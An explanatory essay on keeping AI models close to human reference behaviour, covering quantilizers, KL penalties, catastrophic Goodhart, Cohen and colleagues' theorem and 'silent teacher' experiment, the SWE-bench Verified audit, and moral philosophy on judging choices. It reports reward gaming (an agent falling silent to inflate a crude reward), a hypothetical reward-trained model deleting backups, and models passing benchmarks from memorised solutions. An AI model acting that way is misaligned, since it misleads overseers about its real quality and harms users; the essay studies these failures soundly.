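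Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when this is the best available guarantee. He splits an action's true value into its score and a hidden part that the score misses. If the hidden part is never positive and averages $-k$ over people's actions, a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus $k/f$. If $k$ is 0.1 in the running example, copying people guarantees $0.40 - 0.10 = 0.30$. Moderate selection, with $f = 0.5$, raises the guarantee to $0.60 - 0.20 = 0.40$, but stronger selection, with $f = 0.1$, lowers it to $1 - 1 = 0$.

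The result changes if actions can have hidden benefits. Suppose some human actions have terrible side effects that the score leaves out, others have wonderful ones, and the two roughly cancel out. A quantilizer might discard the wonderful actions because they score badly and keep the terrible ones. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If actions can turn out much better than their scores but only a little worse, the best guarantee comes from either exact imitation or taking the highest-scoring action.

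Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple games in which the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, the player has to drive a car out of a valley to a finishing line, but the score measures only how far right the car is, so an agent that maximises the score stays on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers beat the score-maximising agents in all three games. A quantilizer with $f = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the driving game and in video pinball, the only one of the three games where Carey's theory offered a guarantee. Carey reports in his abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is more favourable than these results.

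MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly when they face a series of decisions. If a quantilizer with $f = 0.1$ makes ten decisions, each one can be ten times as likely as it was for people, so a ten-step plan can become ten billion times as likely. The quantilizer could therefore carry out a harmful plan made of ten slightly unusual steps, even though the same limit would have prevented any single outrageous step.

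### A scorer that gets it backwards

Both methods limit harm relative to the reference, so the limit is less reassuring the more harmful the reference is. A limit of ten times the reference's risk may be acceptable if that risk is negligible, but not if the reference gives bad financial advice as often as people do.

Neither method prevents a bad scorer from making the model worse than a plain copy. Suppose the scorer in the running example swaps the rewards of the best and worst options, giving A a reward of 0 and C a reward of 1. With $b = 0.25$, the factors $e^{r(a)/b}$ are 1 for A, 7.4 for B and 54.6 for C. Multiplying people's shares by these factors and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.5% for A, 21% for B and 78% for C. The expected value is about 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the copy.

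| Method | Value if the scorer is right | Value if it swaps A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| KL penalty, $b = 1$ | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| KL penalty, $b = 0.25$ | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| KL penalty, $b = 0.1$ | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Quantilizer, $f = 0.5$ | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Quantilizer, $f = 0.25$ | 0.70 | 0 |

With $b = 0.25$, the model with the incorrect scorer has a divergence of only about 0.52 from the human reference, compared with 0.69 for the model with the correct scorer. A developer who looked only at divergence would therefore prefer the worse model.

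A complete reversal is an extreme case, but learned rewards do fail in milder ways. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against one reward model and graded them with a stronger one, which stood in for people's real preferences. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, as training moved the language models away from their starting point, the first reward model's score kept rising, while the stronger one's grade rose, peaked and then fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. It supports penalising movement away from the starting point, since a model that stopped near the peak would have kept the improvement and avoided the decline. But the researchers could locate the peak only because they had the second grader, as the score they were training on was still rising.

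### Rare outputs with enormous scores

The bound of $e^{R/b}$ requires rewards to lie in a fixed range, and learned rewards may not. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when rewards can be extremely large. It writes the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the scorer's error. The outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution of people's heights, the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast. In a heavy-tailed one, such as returns on financial investments, it falls more slowly than exponentially, and a single extreme value can dominate the total.

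If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward it likes while staying as close to the reference as it likes. Choose a high threshold $t$, and raise the probability of outputs that score above $t$ to $c/t$. These outputs contribute at least $c/t \times t = c$ to the average reward, so the gain doesn't shrink as the threshold rises. The cost in divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

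As $t$ grows, $c/t$ shrinks and the logarithm grows. For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence from the reference goes to zero. For an exponential tail, the two changes cancel and the divergence stays constant.

The table shows how far from the reference a policy must move to raise the average reward by at least 10 in two invented cases. The reference scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

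| Threshold $t$ | How often the model exceeds it | Cost, heavy tail | Cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed model behaves exactly like the reference on 99,999 occasions out of 100,000. Its average reward has risen by at least 10, but unless the true value is also heavy-tailed, its average value has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that training achieved nothing, not that it caused a disaster.

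Things go much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value has no upper limit, the model's average value then grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The formula for the best model suggests why. The reward factor splits in two:

$$e^{(V+X)/b} = e^{V/b}\,e^{X/b}.$$

If $X$ is independent of $V$ and $e^{X/b}$ has a finite average, the second factor has the same average for good and bad outputs, so it cancels when we rescale. The model then ends up with the same distribution of value as if the scorer had made no mistakes. The average is not finite when $X$ has a heavy tail of large positive errors.

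Independence is a strong assumption, though. The reversed scorer's errors are −1 for A, 0 for B and +1 for C. They are small and not heavy-tailed, but they depend entirely on the value. Even a scorer that is right on average can mislead. Kwa and colleagues describe one whose errors average zero at every level of quality but are large for middling outputs and absent for very good and very bad ones. If a developer keeps raising the score an output needs to be kept, she ends up with middling outputs, because only those can score far above their quality.

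To see which case real reward models resemble, they tested two open ones, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 strings written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. The best string they found in a search for unusually high Starling scores was only 1.9 above the Llama model's average. The Llama model was very unlikely to write that string, so training it to do so 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

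That is reassuring about these two models, but a search can cover only a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. Light-tailed scores also suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and later reward models may differ. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed problem by capping the reward, but this introduces a new error where extreme results matter. For example, a trading system with capped rewards has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a bad one.

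If reward models are light-tailed, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect dependence, meaning that the features that earn an output an undeserved high score may also make it worse. For instance, a reward model that overrates length would favour answers padded with unwanted text. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain how well training on human feedback has worked so far.

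### Close to the copy but far from the person

So far the reference has been an exact copy of people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what goes wrong when it is only a good approximation. (This is Michael Cohen, the computer scientist, not the philosopher who defended ordinary reasoning.) For example, a trusted person would never delete a company's backups, but a model trained to imitate her gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand because its training data can't rule it out. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{copy})$ is about 0.001, which is an excellent fit. A reward-trained model identical to the copy has zero divergence from the copy, but its divergence from the person, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{person})$, is infinite because it sometimes does something she never does.

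This can happen because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Imitation training makes the divergence from person to copy small, and the penalty makes the divergence from trained model to copy small, but together they don't limit the divergence from trained model to person. If deleting the backups earned a high reward, reward training with a budget of 1 nat could also raise its probability from one in a thousand to about 22%.

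A better imitator may not solve this. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could be generating the person's actions and gives shorter programs more weight.

1. Take any program that fits the person's behaviour so far. There is a second program that acts identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns nearly the maximum reward.
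2. The two have made the same predictions about everything up to now, so no amount of past data favours the first over the second.
3. The second program is longer, because it has to describe the event, the reward and a way of searching for high-reward actions. If this takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the second program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the first one's weight.
4. The imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ once the event occurs, and a reward-trained agent can switch to it at a cost of at most $\Delta$ bits of divergence.

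A bit is about 0.69 nats, so if $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the switch would add at most 14 nats of divergence. A real program for finding high-reward actions would surely need more than 20 bits, but the divergence is added only once, however long the agent goes on acting afterwards. The argument holds however trustworthy the person was. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to a person's life, where a baby's second month contains many simple firsts, but an adult's most recent month probably contained some too.

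Limiting total variation distance from the reference would be a worse safeguard than limiting KL divergence, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the person. A limit of 0.1 would let a model move a tenth of its probability to any actions, including ones the person never takes, and only the actions that earn the most reward would gain probability.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a mild version of this failure in a real language model, Mixtral. A reward-trained agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. Mixtral was also the agent's reference, and the researchers limited the agent's total divergence from it over the conversation to either 10 or 20 nats.

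With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student scores a neutral 0.5, and silent turns are short, so the agent could fit many of them into a conversation of fixed length. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of its divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. After those, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent could not make the change in spacing within the limit and was silent less consistently.

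The researchers then had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of conversations. The agent's teaching got worse as it optimised the reward more. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 84.7% and to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. It preferred the 10-nat agent's to the 20-nat agent's 82.3% of the time.

An agent that stays within 10 nats of the reference can still do in every conversation something the reference would do only once in about 22,000, because $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from real teachers even though it is within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. This is plausible, but they didn't count how often teachers fall silent in Mixtral's training text, and some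 transcripts on the internet may well have blank turns because of formatting errors.

The experiment also uses a crude reward that favours many short turns, and a better designed one might have avoided the silence. The penalty still failed, because it was meant to keep the agent's behaviour reasonable when the reward was crude. When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, even though the divergence per word fell. Developers who set limits by tracking divergence per word can therefore miss a complete change of behaviour.

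Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment falls short of their theorem. The theorem's ideal imitator is impossible to build, and they consider today's models and training too weak to show the full failure. The theorem also relies on high-reward behaviour being simple to describe. The experiment doesn't test this, because silence is simple regardless of its reward. It does show that a reward-trained agent can find simple, inhuman behaviour that its reference hasn't ruled out.

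### A copy that asks for help

The proposed solution is an imitator that is cautious about what it hasn't seen. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose two explanations remain for the running example. Under one, the person picks A, B and C 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, and under the other, 30%, 60% and 10%. The imitator uses the lower figure for each option, so it picks A, B and C with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 10%. The remaining 20% of the time, it stops and asks a human.

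If the true explanation is in the set, the cautious copy never gives an action more probability than the person does. Each ratio in the KL formula is then at least as large with the copy underneath as with the person underneath, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{cautious copy}) \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{person}).$$

A model that stays close to this cautious copy must therefore be close to the person. If the person never deletes backups, the copy assigns deletion a probability of zero, and any finite limit on the model's divergence from the copy rules deletion out. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

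Requests for help become rarer over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. The researchers suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of explanations. They hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might leave out the same possibility. They also accept that a system that stays this close to human behavior may never reach the highest levels of performance.

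Even a perfect version would guarantee only closeness to a person. That closeness protects against things the person never does. In the running example, people pick worthless C 30% of the time, so a cautious copy that had learned this would allow C.

### Hedging against errors in the reward

Wang and colleagues (2026) object to the whole approach of keeping a model near its reference. They argue that such limits can be useful but also hold back real improvements and hide the question of what the model should optimise. A penalty reduces the damage that a wrong reward can do, but it does not correct the reward.

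Their alternative changes the reward signal. They suppose that the true rewards for a request differ from the measured ones by at most $\delta$ in total, and they choose the model whose worst-case regret is smallest. Regret is how much value the model loses compared with the best choice under the true rewards. For a model with probabilities $q(a)$, the worst case works out as

$$\delta + \max_a\big[r(a) - \delta\,q(a)\big] - \sum_a q(a)\,r(a).$$

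The middle term is large when an output has a high reward but the model rarely produces it, so the method spreads probability over the outputs that score well. In the running example with the correct scorer, the method always picks A if $\delta$ is 0.5 or less. If $\delta$ is 1, it picks A 75% of the time and B 25%. As $\delta$ grows, it moves towards picking all three equally often.

This formula doesn't include people's shares, so a rare answer with a high reward isn't penalised for being rare, as it would be under a KL penalty. In practice, the model still has to find that answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the method reached a peak score of 1.43 from a stronger reward model that it hadn't trained on. Two standard training methods reached 1.27 and 1.20, and a more pessimistic method, which maximises the worst-case reward instead of minimising regret, reached 0.79. The stronger reward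 model is also learned, so these scores are evidence of quality only to the extent that it judges answers correctly.

Hedging is also limited when the scorer is badly wrong. The reversed scorer is off by 1 for A and by 1 for C, so a $\delta$ of 2 is large enough to cover the true rewards. The method then picks C 58% of the time, B 33% and A 8%, for a value of 0.25. That is better than the KL penalty's 0.11 at $b = 0.25$ but worse than the plain copy's 0.40, because the method still follows the scorer's ranking even though it allows for errors in the exact scores. A developer has to compare the scorer's output with some better source of judgement to choose $\delta$ sensibly or to discover that the ranking is reversed.

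## What could show that a choice is good

A developer who suspects that a scorer has its ranking backwards can look at what happens to people after they choose each option. This evidence doesn't depend on how many people choose each option.

### Results, proofs and tests

A single result can mislead. Suppose one treatment cures 70% of patients and another cures 40%. If a doctor tries each on one patient, the better treatment comes out ahead only 42% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.6$). The two tie 46% of the time, and the worse one looks better the other 12%. With 100 patients on each, the worse treatment almost never comes out ahead. But even a large trial covers only what the doctors measured, so counting cures after a month would not reveal side effects that take ten years to appear.

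A proof about a program doesn't depend on luck, and a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. But the proof establishes only the statement the programmer wrote down. If she requires only that a sorting program always return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. She also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

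Software tests take less work than proofs but are easier to get wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems, each based on a real issue that somebody has since fixed in open-source software. A model receives a description of the issue and changes the code, and it solves the problem if the new code passes tests that the model never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them.

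In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were so narrow that they rejected working code. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others, because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.

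The narrow tests again require imitation. To pass the first problem, a solver has to pick the same name as the original programmer, even though the name doesn't affect whether the code works.

OpenAI audited these problems because a model kept failing them, so flaws are probably less common in the rest of the set. The roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16% of all 500. An audit of failures was also unlikely to find tests that accept faulty code, since models tend to pass those.

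Passing the tests can be misleading too. Every model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, which suggests that it had been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning on one, it recalled a required name from the software's release notes. Its code passed, but that result is poor evidence that the model could repair unfamiliar software.

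### Considered judgement

No test can settle whether the woman with savings owes her brother a loan, but she could use reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls proposed for moral questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, she would start from considered judgements, which are those she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. She has a stake in her own loan, so she might begin with similar cases involving other people.

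Suppose someone thinks that a man who promised his sister money should pay, even if he would now rather buy a car. This suggests the principle that people should always keep their promises. But she also thinks that a father shouldn't give away money his children need for food, even if he promised it. She can add an exception for serious hardship or decide that she was wrong about the father. She keeps adjusting until her principles and judgements agree. In wide reflective equilibrium, the version of this method that Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them.

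Rawls called convictions like hers "provisional fixed points" because she may have to give up any of them. She doesn't have to count how many people share them. Some philosophers do use surveys or interviews, but as material for reflection. In one version of this approach, the philosopher may reject the public's judgements, but if she never adapts her theory to them, she probably isn't reflecting seriously.

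The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that holding a belief confidently doesn't make it credible, so a person's beliefs could all fit together and still be fiction. Someone firmly convinced that we ought to kill at random could reach equilibrium. One defence of the method is that he resembles a scientist so committed to creationism that she reaches absurd conclusions despite following scientific procedure. The comparison is fair, but it implies that a person can follow the method and get a terrible answer, so equilibrium can support a choice but can't certify that it is good.

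People who start from different convictions may also end up with different principles. T. M. Scanlon suggests going back to the points where they diverged and asking who made the better decision at each. If we can't fault either person's decisions, he thinks both views may be equally justified. That may be right, but it doesn't help a designer who has to build one machine for both people.

People can diverge even if they start with the same rule and share intuitions about the cases it covers. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulates people who try to fit a rule to a series of cases, each described by a string of yes-or-no features. When the rule conflicts with an intuition about a case, the simulated person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule or tolerate a looser fit. Everyone in the simulation reaches an equilibrium,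 but getting a group to converge on a small number of equilibria is surprisingly hard.

These simulated people never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that interaction helps real communities agree. Interaction could do this by spreading good arguments or mistakes, so we still have to examine the arguments.

### What a better-informed person would want

We can also ask what a person would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes Brandt's proposal that a thing is good if a person would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". She would repeatedly and vividly bring to mind the facts that could affect her desires, drawing on logic, publicly available evidence and the science of her day.

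Peter Railton requires more knowledge than this. In a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he imagines A+, a version of a person A who knows everything about herself and her circumstances and reasons perfectly about how to get what she wants. A's good is whatever A+ would want A to want. This can differ from what A+ wants for herself. For example, A+ has no use for a map, but would want A to have one if A were lost.

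Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts. A smoker in 1920 could have known everything science had established about cigarettes and still wanted them, so on Brandt's account they would have been good for him, even though A+ would have known about lung cancer. Rosati (1995) sees full information as a natural development of Brandt's view, because restricting knowledge to established facts invites fairly obvious objections.

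These accounts explain how most people could be wrong about what is good for them. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that people's preferences may rest on false information or may have adapted to restricted circumstances. A girl who has never had the chance to go to school, for example, may not ask to go. A system that faithfully imitated her choices wouldn't ask either, but A+ might well want her to ask.

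Nobody can consult A+, so we have to guess her advice from what we know about the person and the facts. People with better information may still want different things. A cruel man who fully understood his victims' suffering might enjoy it more. Railton's definition covers only what is good for the man himself, so it doesn't imply that his cruelty would be right.

### Track records

If we can't judge a choice directly, we can look at how well the chooser has done before. Suppose a question has two answers that seem equally likely, and each person's errors are independent of everyone else's. As with jurors, a vote from someone who is right with probability $p_i$ multiplies the odds of her answer by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. Taking logarithms turns this into a weight for each vote:

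$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The answer with the largest total weight is the most likely to be right. If one person is right 90% of the time, her vote multiplies the odds that her answer is right by 9. Three people who are each right 60% of the time together multiply the odds for their answer by $1.5^3$, or about 3.4. If all three disagree with her, the odds are still about 2.7 to 1 that she is right, and it would take six such people to outweigh her.

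Mannes and colleagues also used past accuracy to select their small crowds. But a good record can come from luck. If 1,000 people guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, on average about one of them will get all ten right. A good record in one subject may not predict accuracy in another, and any faults in the checks used to build a record make it less reliable. A model that had memorised the solutions to SWE-bench Verified would have an excellent record on that benchmark. For moral decisions, we often have no agreed results from which to build a record.

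### Customs that have lasted

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke argued that reformers should distrust their own reasoning when it conflicts with long-standing institutions. A single person knows little, while an old institution may reflect the experience of many generations and serve purposes that nobody notices until it is gone.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people can inherit safe ways of preparing food by copying successful members of their group, without anyone understanding why each step matters. Bitter manioc, a staple root in parts of the Amazon, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan people in Colombia scrape, grate and wash it, then let the solid part sit for two days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste but could leave enough poison to make people ill years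 later, when they would find it hard to trace the illness to the food.

Suppose that a safe method starts with 1% of households and that its odds against the unsafe method grow by 5% each generation, because the people who use it are healthier. After 100 generations, the odds have gone from 1 to 99 to

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 1.05^{100} \approx 1.33,$$

which is a share of 57%. The method's popularity is evidence that it is safe because its safety caused the growth. If a ruler had ordered 57% of households to use it last year, the share would be the same but wouldn't be evidence of safety.

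Selection can also favour a practice for reasons that have little to do with whether it is good. For centuries, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, partly because it improved their chances of marriage. The practice spread and survived even though it crippled the girls.

Dale and Saad (2024) discuss a similar worry about values shaped by natural selection in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If our ancestors acquired a value because it helped them reproduce, whether or not it was correct, we may be in the same position with that value.

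Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. An argument that debunks all our values would also debunk any standard we might use to correct them. It is more useful to ask whether a particular custom would have died out if it had been harmful. Poisonous cooking methods would tend to disappear because people got ill, but foot-binding could hurt girls for centuries and persist because it improved their marriage prospects. Even a well-tested custom may stop working when conditions change, such as when people adopt a new crop that needs different treatment.

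### Does frequency come back in?

One objection is that every standard may ultimately depend on how many people agree with it. People wrote the tests, decided what to measure and accepted the moral principles. If we use another standard to defend one of these, people had to accept that standard too.

Every standard we use comes from people, but it isn't necessarily supported by how many people accept it. Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified to report progress before the audit, but an engineer who noticed that a description never mentioned `get_annotation` would have had a good objection even if nobody else had seen the problem. Having six reviewers helped catch individual mistakes, but they could check each objection by reading the description and the tests.

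A person who chooses B because it is cheaper can learn that it isn't, or that it breaks sooner, and change her mind. A count of how many people chose B leaves out such reasons, so we can only check whether it is accurate and includes the right people. Li describes a proposal by Edelman and colleagues to record values together with their justifications, because bare preferences may come from manipulation, addiction or unequal power.

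The objector can then ask who decides which reasons are good. Knight accepts in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we have little choice but to justify moral principles by appealing to human judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to stop the regress of justification. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without being inferred from others. Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another as parts of a system, and some coherentists guard against circularity by requiring background theories to have support of their own.

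Neither approach guarantees that our moral judgements are right. But the regress doesn't favour judging choices by how common they are, because somebody also has to accept the principle that popular choices are good. If most people reject that principle, it fails by its own standard.

### When matching people is the aim

Sometimes we want to know what people choose, and the frequencies of their choices tell us. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat one. The decision depends heavily on whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

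*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people answered. On one question, 49 people said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. A model that always answered "magazines" would miss how popular newspapers were. Researchers also use models to simulate groups and to try out surveys before giving them to people. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), an opinion question has no single correct answer, and a model does well if its answers match the target group's distribution.

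Someone still has to define the group. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares models with survey answers weighted by demographics. If 70% of respondents are over fifty but only 40% of the population is, each older respondent gets a weight of $4/7$ and each younger one a weight of 2. The weighted answers represent the population better, but researchers must first decide which population to represent and which characteristics to adjust for.

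They also have to choose a measure of closeness. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models matched human experts well by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Most did much worse on a score based on chi-square, which divides each squared error by the share of people who chose that option:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_a \frac{(q(a)-p(a))^2}{p(a)}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+\chi^2}.$$

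Suppose people split 49%, 50% and 1% over three options, while the model splits 44%, 45% and 11%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.026, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. But the chi-square score is about 0.50 out of 1, almost entirely because the model picks the rare option eleven times as often as people do. A researcher who cares about small minorities should look at the chi-square score.

Models often fail to reproduce disagreement among people. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) gave people and models situations with two possible actions. Where people were evenly divided, many models almost always chose the same action, which put them close to 50 percentage points from the human split, the largest gap possible. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models could accurately state a group's likely opinions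 but often failed to reproduce them when giving individual answers. Asking a model for percentages may therefore be better than sampling its answers.

### Training that preserves disagreement

Xiao and colleagues point out that maximising reward alone also erases disagreement. If 51% of people prefer one response to another, the model always gives the first.

A KL penalty doesn't generally fix this. With $b = 1$ and two possible responses, the trained model's odds are the reference's odds multiplied by people's odds. For example, if 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, the trained model's odds of choosing coffee are 7/3 times the reference's.

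| Reference suggests coffee | Trained model suggests coffee |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.6% |

The trained model matches people's preferences only when the reference model is evenly split between the two responses. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the trained model virtually ignores a minority preference. For many pairs in their tests, the reference model gave one response a much higher probability than the other, perhaps because longer responses are much less probable.

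Their solution is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, so that the model maximises

$$\sum_a q(a)\,r(a) - \sum_a q(a)\ln q(a).$$

This is equivalent to a KL penalty with $b = 1$ and a reference that makes every response equally likely. The best model is therefore

$$q(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{\sum_c e^{r(c)}},$$

which matches people's preferences if the reward model describes them correctly. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. They ask for it only where there is no single correct answer and the response depends on opinion or taste.

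In its pure form, the method led one small model to write nonsense, because most possible strings of words are meaningless. The revised method therefore applied the variety bonus only to responses that the reference model gave enough probability, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the average divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's by about 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). Llama's text also became slightly less predictable, and its average response more than doubled in length. Both divergences were measured against a learned reward model, so they don't directly show that either model matched real people's preferences.

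Suppose a reward model learns from the people in the running example. To fit their choices, it must give each option a reward of $\ln p(a)$ plus a constant. Preference matching then produces A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%. This is the faithful copy, which scores 0.40.

Lowering the KL penalty's weight $b$ would not help here, because the reward measures only popularity. If the reference is evenly split, the best model under the penalty picks each option in proportion to $p(a)^{1/b}$, so lowering $b$ has the same effect as lowering the temperature. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) finds that typical training raises people's preferences to the 10th or 100th power. At the 10th power, a 60–40 split becomes about 98–2.

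*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) draws on research into proportional representation in voting to look for methods that represent groups in proportion to their size. A parliament whose makeup matches the electorate's has a fair claim to represent it but can still pass a bad law.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement among the people who rate responses reflects real differences in what they want, so it isn't always noise to remove. But a model can match the group's overall split without giving each person what she wants, just as a restaurant can serve the right proportions of lamb and fish but bring lamb to a diner who wanted fish. On a disputed moral question, a model that gives one view at random may represent the public over thousands of conversations while giving each user a one-sided answer. It could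 represent the disagreement better by describing both views to everyone.

Even a perfect match with the distribution of human answers shows only that a model's answers are representative. Suppose 30% of a town's residents believe a bridge is unsafe, but engineers have inspected it and found it sound. A model that simulates the residents should call the bridge unsafe 30% of the time. A driver who wants to know whether it is safe to cross needs the engineers' findings.
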